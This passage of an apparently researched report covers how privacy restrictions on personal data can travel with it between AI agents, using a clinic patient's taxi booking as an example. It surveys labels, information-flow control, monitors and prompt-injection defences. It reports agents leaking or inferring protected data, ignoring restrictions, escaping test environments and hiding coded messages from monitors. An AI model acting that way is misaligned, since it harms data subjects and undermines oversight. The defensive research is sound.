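The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, provides a structure for writing these restrictions. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each rule applies to an action, such as "use", "distribute" or "delete", and can limit it by date, purpose or recipient. One action, "nextPolicy", lets a sender specify the terms that the next recipient must receive. ODRL grew out of licensing for digital media, and its common vocabulary has no action for training an AI model, so the clinic would have to define one.

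The Data Privacy Vocabulary supplies terms that ODRL lacks, including purposes, kinds of personal data and legal grounds. It arranges purposes in a hierarchy, with direct marketing under marketing, and users can add narrower purposes. A W3C community group maintains it, but it isn't a formal W3C standard. A label can use ODRL for the rules and the Data Privacy Vocabulary for the purposes.

IEEE 7012, nicknamed MyTerms, lets the person propose the terms. According to IEEE (2025), it covers agreements between individuals and online services, including AI agents. The person chooses from a list of standard agreements kept by an independent, non-business organisation, much as an artist chooses a Creative Commons licence. She can offer one or several, and the service accepts one. The standard does not cover negotiation. Both sides or their software sign the agreement and keep matching records.

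Briefly's *MyTerms*, a summary of a news report on the launch, mentions an agreement that limits data to delivering the service and another that covers contributing data to AI training. Ana's phone assistant could offer the taxi company the first agreement before sending her address. If the company accepted, she would have a contract with it, which P3P never gave users.

IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* says the standard, published in January 2026, gives people "full personal agency". That is optimistic, because a taxi company can decline every agreement Ana offers, and it has no more commercial reason to accept one than websites had for writing honest P3P policies. Even if it accepts, the contract doesn't bind the dispatcher unless the taxi company passes the terms on.

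### A label for Ana's pick-up address

The clinic's restriction on the address could be as short as this:

```
data:        item 204, pick-up address
set by:      the clinic, 3 November 2026
purpose:     rides to and from physiotherapy
recipients:  taxi company, dispatcher, assigned driver
expires:     30 November 2026, then delete
training:    no
passing on:  only to these recipients, with this label
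otherwise:   ask the clinic
```

The first two fields identify the data and the party that set the terms, so a recipient can ask that party before using the address in some other way. The item number matches the one in the provenance records.

The purpose is narrow enough to exclude marketing and fleet planning. If it were worded only as "patient transport," the taxi company could read it as covering a study of where patients live.

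The label lists two of the recipients by role, because the clinic may not know which dispatcher the taxi company uses or who will drive. The clinic could require company names, but it would then have to issue a new label whenever the taxi company changed its dispatcher.

After the expiry date, the recipient may no longer use the address and must delete it. The label can't override legal duties to keep records, such as tax rules on invoices.

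"Training: no" prohibits every recipient from using the address to train a model, including one the dispatcher rents from someone else. The clinic includes this field because a short, explicit prohibition is easier for software to check, and harder for a company to dispute, than one inferred from the purpose.

The rule for passing on the address limits who may receive it and requires each sender to include the label. Without that requirement, the driver would get the address with no expiry date.

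The last line covers anything the clinic did not foresee, and it also means that a missing field gives no permission. P3P policies, by contrast, listed what a site did, so leaving out a code implied that the site did not engage in that practice. Leon and colleagues found missing codes in 19% of compact policies, and each omission made a site's practices look better than the site had shown them to be.

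### What MCP and A2A carry

Since March 2025, MCP has had four standard hints that indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. A taxi-booking tool would be marked as making changes and dealing with outside parties. The hints don't describe the data itself, so they couldn't show that Ana's address is private or must be deleted in November.

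MCP also has a free-form field, "_meta", where a developer could put the clinic's whole label. But off-the-shelf software won't read a field it doesn't recognise, as MCP's maintainers pointed out in March 2026. They recommend "_meta" mainly for cases where one organisation runs both sides, or for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard.

The most relevant proposal is SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, which staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in MCP. It would allow labels on tool results and agent requests. A summary of it in the discussion of a related proposal, SEP-1862, lists hints for sensitive data, private data, outside sources and malicious activity, and a field for the data's origin.

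Under the draft, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. If the session's level is *S* and a tool returns data with level *l*, the new level is

*S*′ = max(*S*, *l*).

Suppose the clinic's assistant looks up bus times (low), then opens Ana's record (high), then looks up the weather (low). The level rises to high when the assistant opens the record and stays there. A yes-or-no hint such as "private" likewise stays on once any result turns it on, and the list of sources only grows. The software around the model could then refuse to send anything to an outside tool after the assistant has read private data. Since MCP no longer keeps sessions, that software would also have to track the level.

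The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page for the group working on such labels still listed SEP-1913 as a draft in July 2026, and there is no sign that MCP has adopted it since. A developer, kapil8811, has submitted an experimental Python kit, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which lets servers mark health, financial and other sensitive data and declare where data comes from and where it goes. Even if MCP adopts the proposal, the draft's labels will indicate how careful an agent should be with Ana's address, but not what the dispatcher may use it for or when to delete it.

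An A2A extension could define metadata fields for the purpose the data may be used for, when it expires, and whether it may be used for training. A2A's documentation gives the example of a healthcare extension that requires agents to encrypt patient information and send it in a structured format. A structured format would help with labelling, because it's much easier to attach a restriction to an address field than to half a sentence in a paragraph.

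An agent can refuse clients that don't use a particular extension, but it may ignore a client's request for one, as with tracing. Its reply lists the extensions it has activated. If the clinic's assistant put Ana's address in that first request, it would find out only after sending the address that the taxi company's agent doesn't support labels. It should check the Agent Card first, or leave personal data out of its opening message.

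*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Identity Machines that can check a task's purpose and whether it involves personal data before an agent accepts it. The article is a promotional overview from Google, which launched A2A, and it reports no results on how well the checks work.

### Labels as declarations

All these labels depend on one party setting them honestly and another following them. Under MCP's specification, clients are not to trust hints unless they trust the server that sent them, since a server could describe a tool as read-only and then delete files. MCP's developers disagreed about how useful untrusted hints could be, and one of them, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore them. They compromised by treating every label as a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

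A recipient can also ignore an accurate label. If the dispatcher's software can't read expiry dates, the address stays in its database past that date, even if everyone at the company intends to follow the label.

Agents add a further risk, because the label may pass through a language model. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* that a label in a tool's response protects nothing unless the agent reads, understands and acts on it, and that any of these steps can fail. An agent can also drop or alter a label when it writes to the next agent. Akidau and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Redpanda, which sells a system that keeps such information out of the agent's reach. Still, their conclusion is consistent with the refund test in which an agent wrote down the rule against revealing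 risk flags and then revealed them.

A digital signature from the clinic would expose an altered label, but not a missing one. The EnCoRe project, in which Pearson and Casassa Mont took part, had a sensible fallback for recipients whose systems couldn't process sticky policies. Its software assessed the recipient to determine how much data to release, and removed details if necessary. The clinic could likewise give an unfamiliar taxi company a pick-up point on the corner instead of Ana's home address, if she can manage the distance.

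Labels are still worth sending, because a company that breaks the terms will find it harder to claim it didn't know them if it received them with the data. For some data, such as US substance-use treatment records, the recipient's legal duties can depend on receiving a notice.

### Vague purposes, merged data and excessive strictness

Even honest companies may interpret the same label differently. A purpose in plain words, such as "arranging Ana's care", can be read broadly or narrowly. A code from a fixed list is easier for software to compare, but the list may not include the purpose the sender means. Amazon gave this as its reason for not publishing a full P3P policy, complaining that it could not fully express its practices within the format's "binary limitations". Fixed lists do have this problem, though it was also a convenient excuse for Amazon. A label could include both a code and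 a sentence, with a rule that the narrower reading applies.

Merging data creates conflicts between labels. Suppose the dispatcher's agent puts Ana's address in a route plan with that of a passenger going to the airport. The cautious approach is to allow only what both labels allow:

| Field | Ana | Other passenger | Route plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires | 30 November | 31 December | 30 November |
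| Training | No | Yes | No |
| Purpose | Rides to physiotherapy | Rides to the airport | None in common |

This works for the first two fields, but the merged purpose is empty, so nobody may use the plan even though it uses each address as agreed. Keeping a separate label on each address in the plan would be better. ODRL lets a policy's author decide whether a permission or a prohibition takes precedence when they conflict. If the author doesn't choose, a conflict voids the whole policy, which would leave the dispatcher with no terms.

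Labels on derived data can also be too strict. If the taxi company counts its wheelchair trips for the year, the total reveals almost nothing about Ana, but under a rule that sensitivity never falls, the total would carry the same label as her record. The same rule could stop the clinic's assistant from sending a general leaflet to the translation company because the assistant had read Ana's record earlier that day. Someone needs the authority to lower labels, and the language model is a poor choice because a malicious message might cause it to lower one wrongly.

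Small omissions can also stop work. If the clinic had listed only the taxi company and the dispatcher as recipients, the dispatcher could not have given the address to a self-employed driver. The line "otherwise: ask the clinic" lets the dispatcher ask for permission, but if such requests were frequent, staff would again be tempted to approve them without reading.

Strict labeling requirements can make companies less honest. Internet Explorer's cookie blocking could break parts of a website, so administrators posted whatever privacy codes prevented the blocking, accurate or not. If agents refuse all unlabeled data, developers under pressure to complete bookings may similarly attach a standard label that permits every use.

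## Enforcing restrictions within one operator's system

A label on Ana's address records the clinic's terms, but it doesn't stop anyone from breaking them. The clinic can enforce them inside its own system because its software delivers every message and tool call that its agents write. That software can check a call against the label and block it if it would break the terms.

### Why an instruction is weak

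The easiest measure is to instruct the assistant to send taxi companies only what they need for the ride. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such an instruction makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one, because nothing blocks the call if the model makes it anyway. Ordinary access control blocks calls, but it usually doesn't account for what the agent did earlier. An assistant that is allowed to read patient records and message taxi companies therefore has all the permissions it needs to send a record to a taxi company.

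In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated versions of two business record systems, with and without six written rules on handling data. The rules cut the share of trials in which the final answer contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But they only slightly reduced the share in which protected data entered the model's context, from 55.1% to 52.1%. If the clinic rents its model from another company, that company has the data once it enters the context.

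*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as untrusted and routing all its actions through a reference monitor, which is ordinary software that permits or rejects each action. The paper objects to using a second model to check the first one's messages, because text written to fool one model can also fool the other, and nobody can prove that the second model will apply the intended policy.

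### Labels, and the rule for combining them

Information-flow control gives such a monitor labels to check. It labels each value, updates the labels as values combine, and uses software to block any flow the labels forbid. The technique dates from the 1970s, and two 2025 systems, CaMeL and Fides, applied it to AI agents.

In Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, a label can be the set of parties allowed to read a value. Ana's record might have these labels:

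| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Pick-up address | Clinic, taxi company, dispatcher |
| Phone number | Clinic, taxi company |
| Aftercare instructions, without her name | Clinic, translation company |
| Note about depression | Clinic |

If *L*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, anything derived from both *x* and *y* has the label

*L*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*y*),

which contains only the parties allowed to read both. A message with Ana's address and phone number may therefore go to the taxi company but not to the dispatcher. Before each outgoing call, the software takes the set *R* of everyone who would receive a value *x* and permits the call only if *R* ⊆ *L*(*x*).

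This is difficult with language models because a model combines everything in its context, so the software can't determine which inputs influenced a given sentence. To be safe, it has to assume that all of them did. If the assistant reads all four items in the table, everything it writes afterwards gets the label {clinic}, and it can no longer book a taxi, even with a message that contains only the address.

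### Planning without seeing the data

Fides avoids this by keeping restricted values out of the planning model's context. Ana's booking would go as follows:

1. The assistant looks up Ana's record. The software stores each restricted field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as "record.address".
2. The model writes a booking call that uses the names "record.address" and "record.phone".
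3. The software replaces the names with the real values and checks their labels against the recipient.
4. The taxi company is a permitted reader of both, so the call goes out. If the model had added "record.notes", the software would have refused.

The planning model never reads the fields, so its context keeps its original label. When a task requires reading, such as summarising a letter, the planning model can pass the variable to an isolated second model that has no tools. The summary comes back as another variable with the letter's label.

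CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before any data arrives. An isolated model processes the data. The software that runs the program tracks which values depend on which, so it can refuse to send a message derived from private data to someone who isn't allowed to read that data. Text in a document can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

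The published tests of both systems mostly concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a document or web page. With its checks on, Fides stopped every such attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks. But the checks also blocked legitimate work. On banking tasks without an attack, they reduced an ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% and Fides's from 65.0% to 52.5%. These figures are for GPT-4o, and the more capable o1 made better use of the variables. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data in these tests, not confidential data, so the results do not show how much Fides would reduce oversharing.

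Protecting each agent separately may not protect the messages between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one CaMeL agent treats as untrusted data can become part of its instructions to the next agent, which then trusts it. Their multi-CaMeL design sends instructions and data through separate channels and passes the security information along with the data. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The tests included no rules on private data, but a label on such data can be lost in the same way if the clinic's assistant pastes Ana's address into an ordinary sentence for the scheduling subagent.

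*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys the field as of November 2026. One newer system, GAAP, keeps a record across tasks of what it has disclosed, which could help with cumulative disclosures. Another, LLMbda, has a machine-checked proof that, within a formal model of an agent, there is a limit to how far protected inputs can affect visible outputs. Zhou and Zhang stress that all such guarantees depend on things outside the mechanism, such as accurate labels and sound rules for exceptions.

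### Deliberate release

Exceptions to these restrictions are unavoidable. For example, the taxi company has to know that Ana needs a wheelchair, but that information comes from her medical record, which only the clinic may read. Deliberately releasing restricted information under a rule that permits it is called declassification.

In Fides, such a rule can depend on how much information an answer can convey. For example, the isolated model might read Ana's record and answer only yes or no when asked whether she needs an accessible car. The label records that the answer is limited to yes or no, so the clinic's policy can release it while withholding free text, which could include her discharge letter.

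A yes-or-no answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether a patient has been treated for depression. The clinic therefore has to approve the question as well as the format of the answer. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about authority. When a one-word reply in a workflow decides whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation, the software must check that whoever replied had the right to decide.

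The clinic could have a person approve each release, with the usual risk that staff stop reading the requests. Prudentia, the planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), uses the labels while planning, so it can choose steps that need fewer approvals.

Fides blocks the direct copying of restricted values, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant contacts a wheelchair taxi firm only when a patient's record mentions a wheelchair, the call reveals that mention, whatever the message contains. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by giving every step inside an "if" branch the label of the condition. Ana's booking would then inherit the label of her medical record, and the clinic would have to release it deliberately. Costa and colleagues rejected complete protection of this kind because it would rule out most outside calls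 once an agent had used confidential data.

### Metadata that the model cannot touch

These restrictions fail if the model can change the labels. Akidau and colleagues therefore keep such information in an "out-of-band channel", a route through the infrastructure that the agent cannot read or write to. The channel follows fixed settings that no model interprets, and it works across different companies' databases and messaging systems.

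Their demonstration is an investment service with several clients. An agent asks for a client's holdings without specifying the client. A gateway identifies the client from the agent's login and adds this to the request, so the agent cannot ask for another client's portfolio by mistake or because someone tricked it. The clinic's gateway could add Ana's patient number in the same way, and the assistant could no longer fetch the next patient's address for her booking. The clinic could also store the label for her address in its messaging system and reattach it at every internal hop, whatever the agents wrote.

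The clinic would have to trust the gateway, the login system and the administrators who set the rules. Akidau and colleagues report no measurements of how well the system works.

### A trusted boundary around the tools

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the same company, Redpanda, tested a related design. Their boundary is a program between the agent and its tools that processes every request and response. It can block a request, narrow it or hold it for a person to approve. Before the model sees a response, the program can drop whole records, remove fields and mask sensitive text.

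The data owner's rules set the maximum that any agent may see or do, and the rules for a particular agent can only narrow this. For example, the clinic's records office might let agents read contact details and mobility needs, and the booking assistant's rules could then limit it to the address, phone number and wheelchair request.

The researchers tested the design on 71 tasks with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. They counted a failure when protected data entered the model's context, when an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or when a forbidden change went through. With written rules alone, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2% when the boundary was added. When another model reviewed the agent's replies instead, 58.6% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, because the reviewer received the replies only after the agent had read the data and acted.

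With the boundary, the agents did what the user asked in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1% without it, according to the main judge, a language model. Some of that drop was intended, because the boundary was supposed to deny ten of the tasks and hold two more for approval. Agents completed permitted work without any leak in 58.9% of trials, up from 22.0%.

Removing a value from the context does not protect it if the model can derive it from what remains. In 1,065 trials with the full boundary, four answers contained an exact email address that had never entered the model's context. The agents inferred the address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they would not reveal it.

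In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and saw how many rows matched. A search for "@partner" matched two rows, and searches for two names matched one row each. The clinic would have the same problem if its assistant could count the patients called Ana who take blood thinners, even with the medication column hidden. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, setting a minimum group size or limiting the number of queries, but they tested none of these.

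A database can enforce some limits on how its records are combined. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes software that rewrites each query so that the database checks it against these limits. A hospital could let a doctor see patient profiles and health records separately but refuse to join them without a record of consent. The system checks one query at a time, so it could still allow a series of counts that each look harmless.

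For outgoing data, *ToolMinimize* (2026) intercepts each tool call after the model has written the arguments and rewrites the call to expose less personal data. It is most accurate when the tool's description marks the minimum necessary fields. Otherwise it relies on which fields are marked as required, and a taxi company, for example, may require more data than it needs.

### Placeholders

The clinic can also hide values from the model while letting it use them. *SlotGuard* (2026) replaces sensitive values with typed references before any text goes to a remote model. Ana's address might become "HOME-ADDRESS-1". The label identifies the value as an address, so the model can put it in the right field of a booking, and software on the clinic's side restores the real address just before the call goes out. The replacement has to cover the results of tool calls as well as what people type, because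 much of the sensitive data arrives in those results.

Here the recipient gets the real value, unlike the translation company, which saw only a placeholder for Ana's name. The placeholder protects Ana from the company that hosts the model and from anyone who reads its logs, but it doesn't prevent oversharing. If the model adds the placeholder for the note about depression to the taxi booking, the software will replace the placeholder with the note unless it also checks whether the taxi company may read it.

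The table that links placeholders to values becomes a target for attackers. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) uses new random tokens for each session and restores values only at an authorised tool. It lists the remaining risks, including stolen credentials and the linking of a person's tasks if sessions share tokens. A placeholder also does not hide what the surrounding text reveals. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) counts a value as exposed only if an exact or near match appears in a message to the model's host. A system could pass that test even if the host can identify a patient from the rest of the message.

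Placeholders work well for data that the model only has to pass along, such as a phone number. They work less well for the aftercare instructions, because the model needs the actual text to translate it.

### Judging the whole route in advance

The methods so far check one call at a time. Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, the system that Wu and colleagues built on their analysis of direct, cumulative and transitive violations, looks further ahead. It starts from a graph of the planned task, which shows which agent will pass information to which. Before releasing an item from memory, it checks every handover on the planned route *P*:

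release *a* only if CI(*d*, *u*, *v*, *a*, *ρ* | *D*(*v*)) = 1 for every handover *u* → *v* in *P*.

Here CI returns 1 for an appropriate flow and 0 otherwise. The letters *d*, *u*, *v*, *a* and *ρ* stand for the subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle, and *D*(*v*) is again the record of what *v* has received. In the working system, *D*(*v*) also includes items that *v* has permission to receive but hasn't received yet. This causes some unnecessary refusals, but it prevents the system from separately approving two items that together would reveal too much.

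Suppose the clinic's assistant, the taxi agent and the dispatcher's agent all run on one platform, as they might if a hospital had its own patient transport service. The system has two modes. Full-Scope releases an item only if the whole route is acceptable. Auto-Region passes the item along the route as far as is acceptable, then removes it.

| Item | Acceptable recipients | Full-Scope | Auto-Region |
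|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up address | All three agents | Reaches all three | Reaches all three |
| Phone number | Assistant, taxi agent | Stays in the record | Stops at the taxi agent |
| Date of operation | Assistant | Stays in the record | Stops at the assistant |

Full-Scope prevents the dispatcher from getting Ana's number, but it also prevents the taxi agent from calling her if the driver is late. Auto-Region allows the call but depends on a gate between the taxi agent and the dispatcher. The gate has a list of items that must not pass. It splits each message into short claims, looks for the listed values, and uses two small language models to catch rewordings. It deletes the matching claims, or blocks the whole message if it can't separate them safely. If nothing is on the list for a recipient, the message goes through unread. Messages to agents outside the plan never go through.

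Wu and colleagues tested both modes on 144 invented cases from healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. In each case, four agents shared 30 facts, of which seven were needed to answer five multiple-choice questions. One or two of the agents were compromised and tried to collect protected data.

| Method | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.84 | 81.0% |
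| Check only the release from memory | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Check each handover as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Compared with checking only the release from memory, Auto-Region cut unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% and kept 96.1% of the accuracy, while Full-Scope cut them by 94.1% and kept 93.6%. That baseline is easy to beat because it does not check messages between agents. Comparison with the system that checks each handover as it happens is a better test of what planning ahead adds, and the reductions there are still about 76% for Auto-Region and 90% for Full-Scope.

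The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well the agents did, because each question has four options and an agent that lacks the necessary fact will still guess right a quarter of the time. The results also depend on the models. In the main test, the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the CI judgements came from GPT-5.6 Luna. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was used for both, Auto-Region kept 87.6% of the baseline's accuracy and Full-Scope kept 79.7%.

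The judge is therefore itself a language model. Its task is easier than the assistant's because it assesses one fact at a time, given the recipient's role, task and history, and doesn't have to complete a booking. But it can still make mistakes, and the gate will then enforce them. Judging used an average of 133,100 tokens (short pieces of text) per run with Auto-Region and 144,500 with Full-Scope, which is a lot of computation for a taxi booking.

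### Fixed plans, watched channels and correct labels

The fixed plan that Wu and colleagues rely on can fail. If the first taxi company has no accessible car and the assistant tries another, the route changes, and judgements about the old route no longer apply. The clinic could stop the task and judge the new route from the beginning, but with a busy assistant it might have to do so many times a day. CaMeL has a similar limit, because its planning model writes the program before the contents of the data are known.

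These methods also work only if every message passes through a channel that the software monitors. A single overlooked shared folder can defeat them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' test environments restricted direct internet connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Two compromised agents can also hide messages in a monitored channel by agreeing on a code, a case that Wu and colleagues leave out.

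Finally, someone has to get the labels right, because software enforces a wrong label as strictly as a right one. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring who may read an email from its sender and recipients, which is sensible for most emails but wrong for one that reached somebody by mistake. Restrictions can also be lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system then issues a credential that allows sending mail, without limiting the content or the recipient. Even though the mail service checks the credential correctly, it would deliver anything to anyone. The clinic would make the same mistake if it turned "send this address to this taxi company" into general access to a booking service.

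### When a model rewrites the data

Labelling a model's output according to its inputs works well even when the model paraphrases. The scheduling subagent had Ana's address in its context when it wrote that she lives above the pharmacy, so the note inherits the address's label. Wu and colleagues let a vaguer version of a fact go wherever the original may go, but require a new judgement before it goes anywhere else.

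When an agent merges texts, taking the intersection of their labels protects the result from anyone barred from either part. But it does not prevent cumulative violations, in which a recipient is allowed to read each part but should not see them together. The taxi company, for example, is allowed to read both Ana's address and the times of her physiotherapy. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate judgement for combinations.

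The labels cover only inferences made within the clinic's system. If the clinic's model concludes that Ana had knee surgery, the conclusion inherits the labels of whatever the model read. No label changes when the taxi company's agent reaches the same conclusion, and the clinic's best protection is its record of what the company has already received.

Tracking inputs this cautiously makes labels too strict, as MCP's draft rule would. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), once an agent reads one protected record, its whole context becomes sensitive, and anything it then sends out must pass a check on the destination and sometimes the content. *Flowsh* (2026), which controls the commands that agents run on a computer, gives everything a command produces the combined label of everything that may have influenced it. File labels persist between sessions, so an unnecessary restriction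 could last for months. Eventually everything can have the strictest label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem researchers call label explosion.

More precise tracking would help, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. One approach is to remove an input and see whether the output changes. Costa and colleagues mention a version in which software finds the few messages that matter for a reply and has the model answer again using only those messages. The new reply then needs only those messages' labels. Such methods can miss an input that influenced the output, and that input's label is then lost without anyone noticing.

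The clinic has to decide whether it would rather restrict data unnecessarily or risk losing a restriction, and the answer can differ by type of data. Strict labels make sense for Ana's psychiatric history, because an unnecessary restriction takes a member of staff a minute to review, but if the label is lost, the history could go to a stranger. Losing the label on bus times or opening hours does little harm. The clinic can also avoid much of the problem by giving each job a fresh context that contains only what the job needs. A booking agent that sees only an address, a phone number and a wheelchair request has very little to mix up.

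## Can another company's agent be made to keep the limits?

The clinic's software can block a message that breaks the terms on Ana's address, but it has no power over a message that the taxi company's agent already holds. From then on, the clinic depends on software it doesn't run and people it doesn't employ. The argument that the limits can hold anyway has five premises:

1. The clinic can write the limit precisely.
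2. The limit stays attached while agents summarise, merge and forward the data.
3. The taxi company's agent applies the limit correctly.
4. The taxi company is bound to keep the limit, or has some other reason to.
5. Somebody can detect a breach and trace it to the company responsible.

Premises 1 to 3 are about competence, and researchers have started to test them. Premises 4 and 5 matter when a company understands the limit and would rather ignore it.

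### Writing the limit precisely

For a taxi ride, the first premise largely holds, because software can check the recipients, expiry date and training ban on the clinic's label.

The wording of a restriction matters a great deal when the recipient is a language model. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave agents a sensitive fact with differently worded restrictions and counted how often the fact appeared in output for people who were not supposed to see it.

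| Restriction sent with the fact | Leaks in 48 tests, GPT-5-mini | Leaks in 48 tests, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 |
| The fact "is confidential" | 2 | 2 |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 2 | 2 |

These counts cover exact matches and known synonyms. A second detector that also recognised paraphrases found more leaks, but the big drop came at the same point. A clinic that asks a taxi company to "handle with care" gets about as much protection as if it had sent no restriction.

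Reid and colleagues warn that even a structured field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in practice to the two companies. The clinic might read "Expires 30 November" as an instruction to delete the data, while the taxi company might read it as an instruction to archive it. The companies can prevent most such misunderstandings by defining their terms, but only if they have an agreement to put the definitions in.

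### Does a restriction survive several handoffs?

The second premise is much weaker if models rewrite the restriction at each hop. Wang and colleagues had models summarise conversations from 36 scenarios for another agent, then scored how well the facts and the restrictions survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). With ordinary summaries, GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 for restrictions and 0.99 for facts. With a 25-word limit, its restriction score fell to 0.69, while its fact score stayed near 1. Depending on the model, 25% to 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely from the 25-word summaries.

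Another experiment used 12 scenarios with three hops, and each agent saw only what the previous one had written. When agents passed on everything they had received, the restrictions weakened only slightly, and the decline could have been due to chance. When agents recalled only part of their memory, the score fell between the first and third hop by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek. Leakage did not rise steadily, because later agents sometimes lost the sensitive fact along with the restriction.

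*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for explicit approval. Supervisor agents passed the work down through one, two or three levels. When the user's restriction was lost, this happened at the first handoff more than 70% of the time, however many levels there were. Yet agents took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks with one level and 19.8% with three. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to more agents having the chance to act without the restriction, rather than to more restrictions being lost.

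An agent can also pass on a restriction without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer reports that a document lacks security approval, the next message calls the approval a formality, and the last agent sends the document. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the condition as binding, and 31.9% led to a forbidden action. But a model simulated all the rounds in a single response, so this is weaker evidence about real chains of agents.

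Better models may not solve the problem. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports that in banking compliance tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model lost 22 of 26 relevant facts over two handoffs, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18. However, Xu and colleagues found that teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's restriction in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol seldom took a reserved action itself, but when it delegated to Nano agents under a supervisor, reserved actions occurred in 24.9% of tasks.

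All these experiments took place inside one research team's test system. None followed data between companies that had built their own agents and had their own interests, so nobody has yet tested whether a restriction still holds when data passes from a clinic to a taxi company to a dispatcher.

One remedy is to have ordinary software copy the label unchanged, with a signature that exposes tampering. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with signed lists of a user's requirements. With one small model, the share of attacked runs that ended in a decision violating those requirements fell from 69.4% to 9.0%. But the signature protected only what the first agent had written down. When an attacker inserted one misleading line before the list was signed, the violation rate rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with that model and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another.

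Ana's clinic can avoid much of that risk by having its database, not a model, write the label. Sending the signature is harder. Chen and colleagues point out that A2A allows signatures on Agent Cards but defines no signature fields for messages, so both companies would need an extension.

### Applying the limit

A label that arrives intact works only if its contents are correct and the taxi company's agent follows it. When Wang and colleagues attached a correct list of permitted audiences to each fact, neither of their two main models leaked anything in 48 tests. With errors in 10% of the entries, each model leaked 4 times. When the researchers reversed the lists, the models leaked 44 and 38 times, about as often as with no restriction.

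Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a user's limits. In the first, each agent passed a policy to the next under the narrowing rule. This eliminated reserved actions, but agents narrowed the policy so much that the software blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required, and task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. In the second, software checked each action against a policy drawn from the user's original request and stored outside the chain of agents. Some reserved actions still went through, but the checks blocked at most 3.5% of required calls.

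These results are evidence against relying on narrowing alone across a long chain. They favour a version of the last line on Ana's label, "otherwise: ask the clinic". The dispatcher's software could look up the clinic's current terms before any new use of the address, which would also let the clinic withdraw permission. But the clinic would have to run a service that answers at all hours, and the dispatcher could skip the lookup.

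A well-built agent at a willing company could therefore keep the limits on an address most of the time. The remaining question is how well built the available services are and how willing their companies are to keep the limits.

### What third-party tools do now

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) looked for privacy leaks in MCP servers on several online marketplaces. Its counts for six of them work out to leaks in about 11% of developer tools and 16% of API development tools, though a server listed on two marketplaces may be counted twice. The study associates leaks with the largest categories, but those categories also contain the most servers, and API development, the smaller of these two, has the higher rate. Even if a server has no detected leak, the company that owns it could still sell its logs.

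There is less evidence on whether privacy policies disclose what the tools collect. In 2024, researchers found that only 5.8% of the outside services connected to custom GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) clearly disclosed their data collection. That figure is now out of date, and there seems to be no comparable one for MCP servers.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) explains that the model decides what to send by interpreting the tool's description, so vague wording can lead to unwanted data collection. If a taxi tool asks for "any relevant passenger information", the model could mention Ana's knee.

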